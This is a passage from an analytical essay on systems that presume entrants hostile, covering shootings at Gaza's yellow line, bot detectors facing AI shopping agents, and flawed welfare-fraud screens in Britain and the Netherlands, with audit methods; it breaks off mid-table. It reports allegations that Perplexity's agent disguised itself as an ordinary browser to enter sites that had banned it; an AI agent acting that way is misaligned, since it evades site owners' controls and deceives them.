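Some officers objected to the softer procedure because they expected Hamas to see it as weakness and test the troops further. That risk is real, and so is the danger to soldiers who approach a person carrying explosives. But these risks concern the harm a missed attacker does, which has to be weighed against how many of the people crossing are innocent. An arrest procedure lets soldiers gather evidence before using lethal force, although a bullet in the leg can still kill.

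#### A line that moves

Estimates of the share of Gaza under Israeli control have risen since the ceasefire, though not steadily, perhaps because they measure different things. The Jerusalem Post put "operational control" at about 70 percent in June 2026. *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) gave a figure of about 64 percent in October, and *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say* (al-Mughrabi, 2026) gave two-thirds in November.

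Reuters' *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026) reported in July that residents and Hamas officials had counted at least five places where the line had moved forward within days. In the Zeitoun district of Gaza City, a resident named Assem Dawla said that the line had reached Salah al-Din Street and that his family was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time since the war began. Ben Kimon and Halabi relay later reports from Gaza of an advance of dozens of metres.

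Defence officials told Ben Kimon and Halabi that moving the line improves control of areas where Hamas is regrouping or preparing attacks. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the military concluded that it should meet threats well before they reach Israeli communities. This is a reason for holding more ground, but it doesn't make the people already living there more likely to be hostile.

In August, COGAT, the Israeli authority that handles civilian affairs in Gaza, warned residents that it was "absolutely forbidden to approach the Yellow Line" (Kempinski, *COGAT's unusual warning to Gazans*, 2026). But in Jabaliya, in northern Gaza, the yellow blocks and earth banks stood beyond the line shown on Israel's own maps, according to satellite analysis in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Turning the Yellow Line Splitting Gaza into a Physical Barrier* (2026). A resident who checked the official map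 could still have been on the wrong side of the blocks.

A physical barrier might reduce accidental crossings. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had built more than 14 miles of earthen barrier near the line, through Palestinian communities it had demolished. The military has since completed a trench and embankment along the line in southern Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*. A trench is hard to cross by mistake, so people who cross it are more likely to mean to, although some will only be trying to go home. The barrier offers no protection if soldiers move past it. *Israel launches ground operation in central Gaza, dozens flee* (al-Mughrabi and Issa, 2026) reported that tanks advanced west of the line into central Gaza on 18 November and that dozens of displaced people fled their tents and shelters.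 Some residents said it was the first such advance since the ceasefire.

#### What is known about the sensors

Public reporting does not establish which sensors detect people crossing the yellow line, or whether any weapon there fires without a person's decision. Soldiers watch from about 30 outposts, and Ganot's report includes drone footage from beyond the line. JNS's *Israel builds new barrier along Gaza’s ‘yellow line’* (2026) calls the barrier part of a "high-tech security zone". The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* describes technology for the border fence, which is separate from the yellow line. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI-Enabled Military Technology in Gaza Conflict* reports that Israeli troops used AI-enabled rifle sights to shoot down drones earlier in the war, but this does not show what they use on people at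 the yellow line.

The officers described soldiers who fired under orders, and did not mention AI. An audit of the equipment would not have found the order to shoot, because a battalion commander gave it in a briefing.

### Privacy tools and AI agents

Websites use bot detectors to keep out automated visitors, such as programs that guess passwords or copy whole sites. Some detectors check visitors against lists of suspect addresses. Others use machine learning to score how a visitor's browser behaves. Many are designed on the assumption that a visitor who hides their address or doesn't act like a person means harm.

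Tor is free software that hides its users' IP addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. A website sees only the address of the last computer, which many people share. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and in 2016 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that 94 percent of the requests it saw from Tor were malicious. The Tor Project, which develops the software, suspected that Cloudflare was counting every request from an address that had ever sent spam as malicious.

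Even if Prince was right, the figure is a share of requests, not people. Suppose 990 people each load ten pages through one address, while ten others run scripts that send 15,500 requests each. About 94 percent of the requests are malicious, but a site that blocks the address shuts out 99 honest people for each abusive one. Sheharbano Khattak and colleagues found in *Do You See What I See?* (2016) that 3.67 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users or gave them worse service.

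The mix of people using privacy tools can also change suddenly. In July 2025 Britain began requiring websites with pornography to check visitors' ages, and many adults turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. One provider, Proton VPN, reported that sign-ups from Britain had jumped by more than 1,400 percent. Suppose 60 fraudsters and 198 honest customers use a VPN to visit a British online shop each day, so 23 percent of its VPN visitors are fraudsters. If the number of honest VPN users rises to 990, the share falls to about 6 percent, even though the shop has the same customers and the same fraudsters.

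AI agents are now changing who is behind automated visits. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet browser began to open pages, compare prices and fill in order forms for ordinary customers. A bot detector is right to classify such a visitor as automated, but automation is no longer good evidence that no customer is involved.

Two disputes in 2025 were about that difference. In August, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its software to get into sites that had banned it. Perplexity replied that its software was fetching pages that users had just asked about, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. In November, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, alleging that it was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser while shopping in customers' accounts. Perplexity argued that an agent has its user's permission, so it may do whatever the user may do.

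In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts, reasoning that it had the customers' permission but probably not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

Amazon's complaint is a refusal of entry, which a shop can defend even when the customer is innocent. A shop that closes the customer's account for fraud or reports the card is presuming hostility and needs other evidence.

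OpenAI's agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a site can confirm which company's software is visiting. A password-guessing program can copy the agent's behaviour but can't forge its signature. However, the signature doesn't show whether the person who sent the agent is using a stolen card. A site that stops blocking signed agents therefore still needs to measure fraud among them, and to measure it again as more customers use them.

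### Britain's child benefit suspensions

A fraud screen can go wrong even when the mix of claimants barely changes, as Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), found in 2025. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and people who move abroad generally lose it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reviews how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' names with airline passenger records and sent HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

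The Home Office had advised HMRC not to rely on the travel data alone to decide where people lived. The records showed who was booked to fly, which was not always who flew. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by sea could appear never to have returned.

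In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff checked payroll records and removed claimants who were still working in Britain. HMRC then stopped payments to 3,656 people while it made enquiries, and found 61 percent of them ineligible.

The full scheme began in August 2025, and by the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC had moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it had to use. It sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered five years instead of the previous 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. It had missed the change because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot.

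| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check explains only part of the fall from 54 to 38 percent. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 people with payroll evidence at the start, about 49 percent of the remaining 18,467 would have been ineligible, compared with 61 percent in the pilot. The longer period probably accounts for some of the rest, because it could catch a family that had spent four months abroad years earlier and it raised the risk of flagging claims for children born after the absence. HMRC's explanation is that it had begun letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, which may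 have let some ineligible claimants through.

In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive gave later figures (Marks, 2026). By 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and about 9,300, or 39 percent, as ineligible. In Northern Ireland it had questioned 826 people, of whom 744, or 90 percent, were eligible. Many people there fly out and return through the Republic of Ireland, crossing a land border where no airline records them.

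If "hostile" means fraudulent, the true hostile share could be well below 39 percent, because "ineligible" claimants are not necessarily dishonest. Most child benefit fraud and error comes from people who have not reported a change, and the ineligible group also includes people who never replied. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported in January that 5,600 claimants had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country.

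The automation was modest. The auditors describe software that matched records, not machine learning, and HMRC told them that staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and decided eligibility. HMRC restored a payroll check within weeks of the first complaints. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it added ferry and rail records, gave people a month to reply before stopping their payments and opened only 50 cases a week at first.

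### Counting and sampling entrants

An owner can often spot changes in who enters the zone early by counting everyone who enters, not only those the system flags, and by breaking the count down by place, time and type. A jump from 60 entrants to 1,000 is obvious without a statistical test. A website should count VPN users, signed agents and unsigned automation separately, because a rise in one group may not show in the total.

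Counts don't show who is hostile, so the owner also has to investigate a random sample of the people who enter. A small sample is enough to detect a large change. Twenty people chosen at random from those entering the strip would include about 17 fighters before the residents returned and about one afterwards. Where the response is lethal, soldiers can sample only the people they watched or stopped and did not shoot.

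To detect changed data, the owner can keep a set of known cases and run them through the system every month. HMRC could have used 1,000 claimants it knew were living in the UK, including some in Northern Ireland and some who had once worked abroad. When the period grew from one year to five, the matching would probably have flagged more of them, even though the overall match rate was steady.

### Working back from the flag rate

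A detector that has some ability to tell hostile entrants from innocent ones can provide an early estimate of a changed base rate before anyone finishes an investigation. The flag rate is made up of two parts:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging it gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags 9.9 percent of entrants, the base rate is (9.9 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 10 percent, and 91 percent of its flags are right. If the flag rate falls to 2.78 percent, the base rate has fallen to 2 percent and only 65 percent of flags are right.

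With 2,000 entrants a week, chance can also easily move the flag rate by 1.3 percentage points either way at the higher level, which moves the estimated base rate by about 1.5 points. The method fails for a sensor that reports only presence, because its detection rate and false-alarm rate are equal and the formula divides by zero. The number of alarms in the strip then doesn't show how many of the people are fighters.

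The formula also assumes that the detector's own rates have not changed, which is a more dangerous weakness. Suppose the base rate falls from 2 to 1 percent while a change in the data raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.9 percent. The system still flags 2.78 percent of entrants, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 65 to 32 percent. An owner who watches only the flag rate would miss this, as HMRC did. The owner can detect the higher false-alarm rate by checking the known cases.

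### A running total that raises an alarm

Most drift is gradual, so each week's figures look like ordinary random variation. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures from the expected value until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose an owner approved a system because 80 percent of its flags were right, and would want to stop using it if the share fell to 60 percent. Each week an investigator checks 20 randomly chosen flags, and should find about four innocent entrants at 80 percent or eight at 60 percent. The owner adds the week's number of innocent entrants to a running total, subtracts six, the midpoint between four and eight, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches five.

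| Week | Innocent entrants among 20 flags | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

A manager who saw only week 7 could dismiss it as chance, since about one week in 100 has nine or more innocent entrants even when nothing has changed. The total also includes the previous three weeks. With these settings, a system that stays at 80 percent would set off a false alarm about once in eleven years, and a sudden fall to 60 percent would take about three weeks on average to detect. A lower alarm level would detect the fall sooner but raise more false alarms.

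The investigator has to finish all 20 cases, because the easy ones close first. In the child benefit scheme, the ineligible share of closed cases was 19 percent at the end of October, 8 percent in November and December, and 41 percent by February. Families who were entitled to the money sent proof quickly or had payroll records, while HMRC took longer to decide against people who did not reply. An owner who had put the November figure into a cumulative sum would have greatly underestimated the ineligible share. The owner should add a week's sample to the sum only when every case in it has an answer, and can run a second cumulative sum on the entrant counts, which are available at once.

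### Making the presumption expire

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who run a system often have reasons to keep it running. If approval expires automatically, whoever wants to continue using the system has to get it renewed.

The expiry date should depend on how fast the zone could change. In the strip with 50 fighters and ten other people, suppose up to ten residents could return each week. A response that needs an 80 percent chance of hostility allows at most 12 innocent people among 50 fighters, and returning residents could reach that limit in under two days. A response that needs only a 50 percent chance allows 50, which would take four weeks to reach. The owner might approve the severe response one day at a time and the milder one for two weeks.

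Some events should end the approval at once, whatever the date, including a ceasefire, a moved boundary, a new data source or period, a dropped check and the arrival of a new kind of entrant. Under such a rule, every advance of the yellow line would have required a new count of the people living behind it before the soldiers there could presume anything about them. HMRC's rule would have covered the change from one year of travel data to five, if someone had compared the data HMRC received with the data it had approved. That comparison matters again because Marks wants to lengthen the period deliberately, with safeguards against counting absences from before the claim began.

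To renew, the owner should have to produce evidence gathered since the last approval, including a new count, a new random sample and the results for the known cases. A named person should sign it. A renewal that repeats earlier figures should fail.

Commanders and security teams will rightly object that an attack may come on the day the approval lapses, and that a ship or a hospital network can't simply switch off its defences. The approval should lapse to a milder response. For example, a gun could recommend firing instead of firing, or a network could pause a connection instead of locking an account. During an attack, a senior officer could restore the stronger response for 24 hours, as long as each use is recorded and the next one needs a new reason.

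## Checking outcomes independently of the system's own records

The evidence for renewing a system is only as good as its outcome labels, which record whether each flagged entrant turned out to be hostile. In many systems, the presumption of hostility behind the flag also decides the label. An agency that gets no answer to a fraud notice records the claimant as a confirmed fraud, and a unit that shoots someone dead inside a closed zone records that person as a fighter. The share of flags confirmed is then high whether or not the system works.

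The invented system from earlier flags 585 of 10,000 entrants, of whom 90 are hostile. Suppose an agency writes to all 585 and counts every failure to reply as fraud. If all 90 hostile entrants and 40 percent of the 495 innocent ones fail to reply, the agency records 288 confirmed frauds and reports that 49 percent of its flags were right, when the true figure is 15 percent. The agency can also report that it caught every fraud it knows of, because it has no record of the ten hostile entrants it missed.

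### Labels that follow from the presumption

In the US drone strikes discussed here, people chose the targets and classified the dead. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government in effect counted every man of military age killed in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence gathered afterwards proved him innocent. Officials told the newspaper this was simple logic, because people near a senior al-Qaeda member were probably up to no good. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published an official count for 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed. The government denied that it deemed all military-age men near a target to be combatants. It acknowledged that outside organisations put non-combatant deaths at about 200 to about 900, but argued that it had information they lacked. Both accounts could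 be true if the practice had changed, but nobody outside the government could check, because it published totals without a list of cases.

In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts from soldiers who had served in the Netzarim corridor, a strip that Israeli troops then held across the middle of Gaza. They described a line beyond which troops shot anyone who entered. One officer recalled an announcement that the division had killed more than 200 militants, although the army had confirmed only ten of the dead as known Hamas members. The military replied that its forces there followed procedures and orders approved by senior commanders. The announcement counted all of the dead as hostile, but on the officer's figures the hostile share was somewhere between 5 and 100 percent, since the others could also have been fighters if the army's lists were incomplete.

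A similar gap appeared in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military called the figures incorrect but did not specify which ones. The two counts imply that about 17 percent of the dead were fighters, which is better read as a minimum than as an estimate because the database left out fighters nobody had identified.

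Benefit agencies produce the same kind of label, with less deadly results. Michigan discovered its 93 percent error rate only when it reviewed its cases, and Britain's tax authority counted people who never replied among those who had left the country. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, has cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). The department blamed procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". Until they were cancelled, those penalties would have looked like correctly detected fraud.

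Officials can also record their own errors as the claimant's. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) repeats an objection that the auditor has made since 2018-19. If a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP may record a claimant error, even though its own computers hold the figure. The auditor would call this an official error. DWP estimated that this cause led to £62 million in overpayments across the benefits it measured in 2025-26.

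### Selective labels

An agency that labelled its flagged cases perfectly would still know nothing about the people it had not flagged. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with their main example, bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can miss a court date or commit another crime in the meantime. Records of past cases therefore lack these outcomes for detained defendants, though a risk-scoring tool is supposed to predict them. Testing the tool on released defendants alone covers only the people judges already trusted enough to release.

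An agency that screens claims for fraud sees outcomes only for the claims it investigates. As with Michigan's review, it can't calculate a detection rate from those outcomes. It also can't tell whether the screen works better than choosing claims at random.

Statistical adjustment can't fully repair this when the person who chose the cases knew something that isn't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who has information the algorithm lacks. For one way of scoring errors, the paper can then give only a range for the answer. It gets a single figure only by assuming that selection was unrelated to the true outcome among people with the same records, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. Choosing cases at random makes both assumptions true, which is the main argument for auditing a random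 sample.

Retraining makes the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who publishes a scoring model, learns the outcome only for people who score above a threshold, and then must choose the next model. The obvious method, which the paper calls naive, is to train only on the selected people.

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 shift workers and 1,000 office workers, and 20 people in each group are committing fraud. Its first model uses a crude rule about irregular hours, so it flags 200 shift workers and 50 office workers, but within each group it is no better than chance at finding fraud. The flagged shift workers include 4 real frauds, and the flagged office workers include 1. Half of the innocent people flagged among the shift workers miss the agency's letter, as do a tenth of those flagged among the office workers, and the agency labels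 them all as frauds.

| | Shift workers | Office workers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cheats | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Real cheats among the flagged | 4 | 1 |
| Innocent people labelled as frauds | 98 | 5 |
| Frauds in the agency's records | 102 | 6 |

The records now show fraud as 17 times more common among shift workers, although the true rates are equal. A model trained on these records will give shift workers higher scores, even if no programmer wrote the presumption into it. The agency will then flag more of them, and the next year's records will seem to confirm the pattern.

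### Drawing and judging the sample

An independent audit replaces the system's labels with new ones, made by people who gain nothing from a particular answer.

1. Write down what counts as hostile, and what evidence would show it, before anyone opens a file. Silence should not be on the list.
2. Take the complete log of detections and let a random number generator choose the cases. The owner's staff should not pick them, and should not swap out a case because the file is thin or the person has moved.
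3. Mix in a random sample of entrants the system did not flag. Remove the score, the title of the alert and anything else that reveals which is which.
4. Have two people judge each case separately, using evidence the detector did not have. Let them answer "cannot tell".
5. Add test entrants whom the auditor knows to be innocent.
6. Calculate the results, for each group of entrants as well as overall, and publish them with their uncertainty.

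The third step keeps the flag from influencing the reviewers the way it can influence a supervisor. Mixing the cases also lets auditors compare the system's judgments with the reviewers', since both have judged the same people.

The fourth step prevents undecided cases from being presumed hostile. Suppose the reviewers examine 200 flags and find 120 hostile entrants, 60 innocent ones and 20 they can't decide. The innocent share is then between 30 and 40 percent, before allowing for chance. An owner who counts the 20 as hostile gets 30 percent, but only by assuming an answer the reviewers couldn't reach.

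Known innocents are the only cases in the audit where the truth is certain. Unlike a red team, they behave normally and don't try to beat the system. An agency might recruit people with irregular wages and complete payslips, and put copies of their records through the screen. If the screen flags 8 of 100, its false-alarm rate is about 8 percent for people like them. The auditor can also slip their files into the reviewers' pile, as in the test of supervisors. If the reviewers call 10 percent of known innocents hostile and never miss a real cheat, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a finding of 70 percent hostile to 67 percent.

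### How many cases to examine

If the reviewers find 60 innocent entrants in a random sample of 200 flags, with no undecided cases, the best estimate is that 30 percent of all flags are wrong. The sample might by luck contain too many or too few. For a share p found in a sample of n, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points. The true share is probably between 24 and 36 percent. The system's hostile share is then between 64 and 76 percent, enough to lock an account under the invented ladder of responses and far too low for a fine.

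| Flags examined | Innocent entrants found | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 30% | 13 points |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 6 points |
| 800 | 240 | 30% | 3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The total number of flags hardly matters, so 200 cases work nearly as well for a system that raises two million flags as for one that raises 5,000. But the auditor needs that many cases from each group they want to report on. If a sample of 200 includes only 12 people over 65, the auditor can learn almost nothing about that group from it.

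Even if an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the error rate could still be 1 percent, by the rule of dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, an owner who fines 50,000 people a year based on the system would fine 500 innocent people.

The unflagged sample has to be larger, because hostile entrants are rarer in it. The invented system leaves 9,415 entrants unflagged and misses 10 hostile ones. An auditor who examines 300 unflagged entrants will most likely find no hostile ones, and can conclude only that fewer than about 1 percent of the unflagged group are hostile. One percent of 9,415 is 94, so on this evidence the system might have caught as few as 90 of 184 hostile entrants, about half. With 3,000 cases the auditor would expect to find about three, which would put the detection rate between roughly 77 and 98 percent. The auditor needs fewer cases if they examine more of the entrants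 who scored just below the trigger, where missed cases are likely to be, and then weight the results. If the auditor checks one in ten of the near misses and one in 100 of the rest, a hostile entrant found in the first group counts as ten and one found in the second as 100.

### Housing benefit, in the pilot and in use

DWP's screen for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with rent, is a simple case in which outside pressure led to a figure for the share of flagged cases that were hostile. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the tool weighs details such as a claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy, and does not use AI or machine learning. Councils review the claims it ranks as riskiest. Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing benefit accuracy* describes a national list of 400,000 cases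 and says the reviews are meant to find changes of circumstances that claimants have not reported.

In the pilot, 64 percent of the high-risk claims turned out to be wrong, and DWP went ahead on that basis. The campaign group Big Brother Watch then used freedom of information law to obtain the results from live use.

| Period | Flagged claims found to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Pilot | 64% |
| 2020-21 | 37% |
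| 2021-22 | 34% |
| 2022-23 | 37% |

About two-thirds of the flagged claims were therefore legitimate. More than 200,000 people went through unnecessary reviews, which cost about £4.4 million. Nobody has publicly explained the drop. The pilot may have covered only the highest scores, or early reviews may have corrected the worst claims. An owner who treated the pilot's figure as permanent would have been wrong for three years in a row.

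The case for the screen is better than the headline suggests. Every pound spent on full reviews in 2021-22 saved £2.71. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, looked at algorithms in a sample of 11 local authorities and found no evidence that they had harmed claimants. A hit rate of 37 percent is easily high enough to justify asking claimants about their rent, but not accusing them, because a wrong award may be an honest mistake. The published figures cover only flagged claims, so they don't show whether the screen finds more errors than random selection would.

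DWP has had a similar disappointment with its larger programme of Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that staff found 20 percent of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25 to be incorrect, against an expected 24 percent, although estimated savings over three years beat the forecast. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose the claims, with staff still making every decision. If DWP selects a share of the reviews at random, it will be able to tell whether the model is any better at finding incorrect claims.

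### The model for Universal Credit advances

DWP already uses one machine-learning model at scale to score requests for advances, the loans that cover new claimants until their first Universal Credit payment. The model sends the riskiest requests to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that was released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

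The fuller audit, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025 and contains several parts of a sound design. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones. Staff do not see a risk rating or know that the model made the referral. DWP compares how often they confirm fraud in each group and reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective.

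The share of flags that are right depends on both that ratio and how common fraud is. If 1 percent of requests in the random sample are fraudulent, 2.9 percent of the flags are right, and if 10 percent are fraudulent, 29 percent are right. The assessment gives no absolute rate. DWP's estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 ranges from zero to £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid, or at most 7.5 percent. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of the flags would be right, and more than three in four would concern legitimate requests. This calculation is rough because the estimate measures money rather than requests and excludes fraud that DWP's controls had already stopped.

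DWP counts a referral as correct if the member of staff refuses the advance, so the outcome label is that person's decision. The assessment describes no later check of those refusals. If staff find foreign documents harder to verify and refuse more often when in doubt, the model will look accurate when it flags foreigners.

The group results need reading with that in mind.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
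|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16 to 24, compared with 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55 to 65, compared with 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |

Referrals of non-UK nationals are right about as often as those of UK nationals. But if a group is referred 2.27 times as often and the same proportion of referrals are wrong, its members are also 2.27 times as likely to be referred wrongly. The model refers people aged 55 to 65 more often, and those referrals are right less often. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and decided to retrain it. But it saw minimal concern of discrimination and kept the model running, partly because a legitimate request that the model flags typically waits only one extra day.

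Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to test race or disability. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that this may have made the systems "untestable for discrimination". An independent auditor could collect the missing data by asking a random sample of flagged claimants directly.

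Retraining raises the feedback problem again. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official register entry from December 2025, gives the model's training target as the outcomes of past advances. A model trained that way learns which advances earlier staff refused. The random sample reduces this danger if DWP includes it in the training data and weights it properly, but DWP withheld the description of the data from the entry on the grounds that it could help fraudsters.

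In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model identified over three years, saving less than £5 million. The letter attributed most of the fall in advances fraud to wider controls and added that DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent. The random sample in the fairness assessment could supply at least a first estimate of that proportion. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers. It said that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which is consistent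 with a model that refers requests to staff for a decision on payment. An auditor who wants later figures should start with the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about DWP's own assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and it investigated about 1,000 of the top-ranked people each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes the best-known audit of a Dutch city's model, in which the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained Rotterdam's model, its source code and, through the city's mistake, its training data.

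About half of the people in the training data had a label for some kind of illegality, compared with about 21 percent of the recipients Rotterdam had chosen at random. The city had done the random check that most owners skip, but it had pooled the results with anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men in one neighbourhood. The model therefore learned partly from officials' choices about whom to investigate. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880, and the model gave young people higher scores.

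Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. Increasing the 21 percent rate for random selection by half means about 32 percent of the model's flags were correct, so again about two in three flagged people had done nothing wrong.

To test for bias, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data that differed in a single characteristic and scored both. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as fluent speakers. Like a test with invented entrants, this method shows which groups the model flags more often. But the journalists did not have the outcome labels, so they could not measure whether the model was right more often about one group than another. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had suspended the model in 2021, after its own tests found bias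 that remained despite four changes to the variables.

According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam audit, the city built a model with 15 inputs to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Before letting the model affect any applicants, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate those it flagged. The model wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners.

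The results also show how much depends on the measure. For the original model, the city's figures were these.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row shows that an innocent non-Dutch applicant was far more likely to come under suspicion than an innocent Dutch one, though an auditor who looked only at the last row would think the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. When the true rates differ between groups, no adjustment can make every row equal, so the owner has to choose which row matters and give a reason. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly.

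Amsterdam reweighted the training data, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared. From June to August 2023 it used the new model on all incoming applications. The new model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was supposed to produce fewer investigations and more rejections, but investigations went up and the hit rate barely changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

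Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, this is a rare case in which a system's owner stated its aims in advance, measured the outcome and stopped. Part of the trouble was visible at the start, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks*, by Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues, proposes evaluating public-sector AI on a random sample before any pilot, which would reveal such a mismatch early.

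### When the flagged person is dead

A wrongly accused claimant can produce a payslip, but a dead person can't explain what they were doing in the zone. Similarly, when doctors withdraw treatment from an unconscious patient, nobody learns whether that patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions in the usual way for patients whose outcomes are certain, and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened for the others. An auditor of killings can likewise report separate results for people someone has identified and people whose status rests on judgement.

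The evidence should come as far as possible from sources that the unit that fired does not control.

| Source | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
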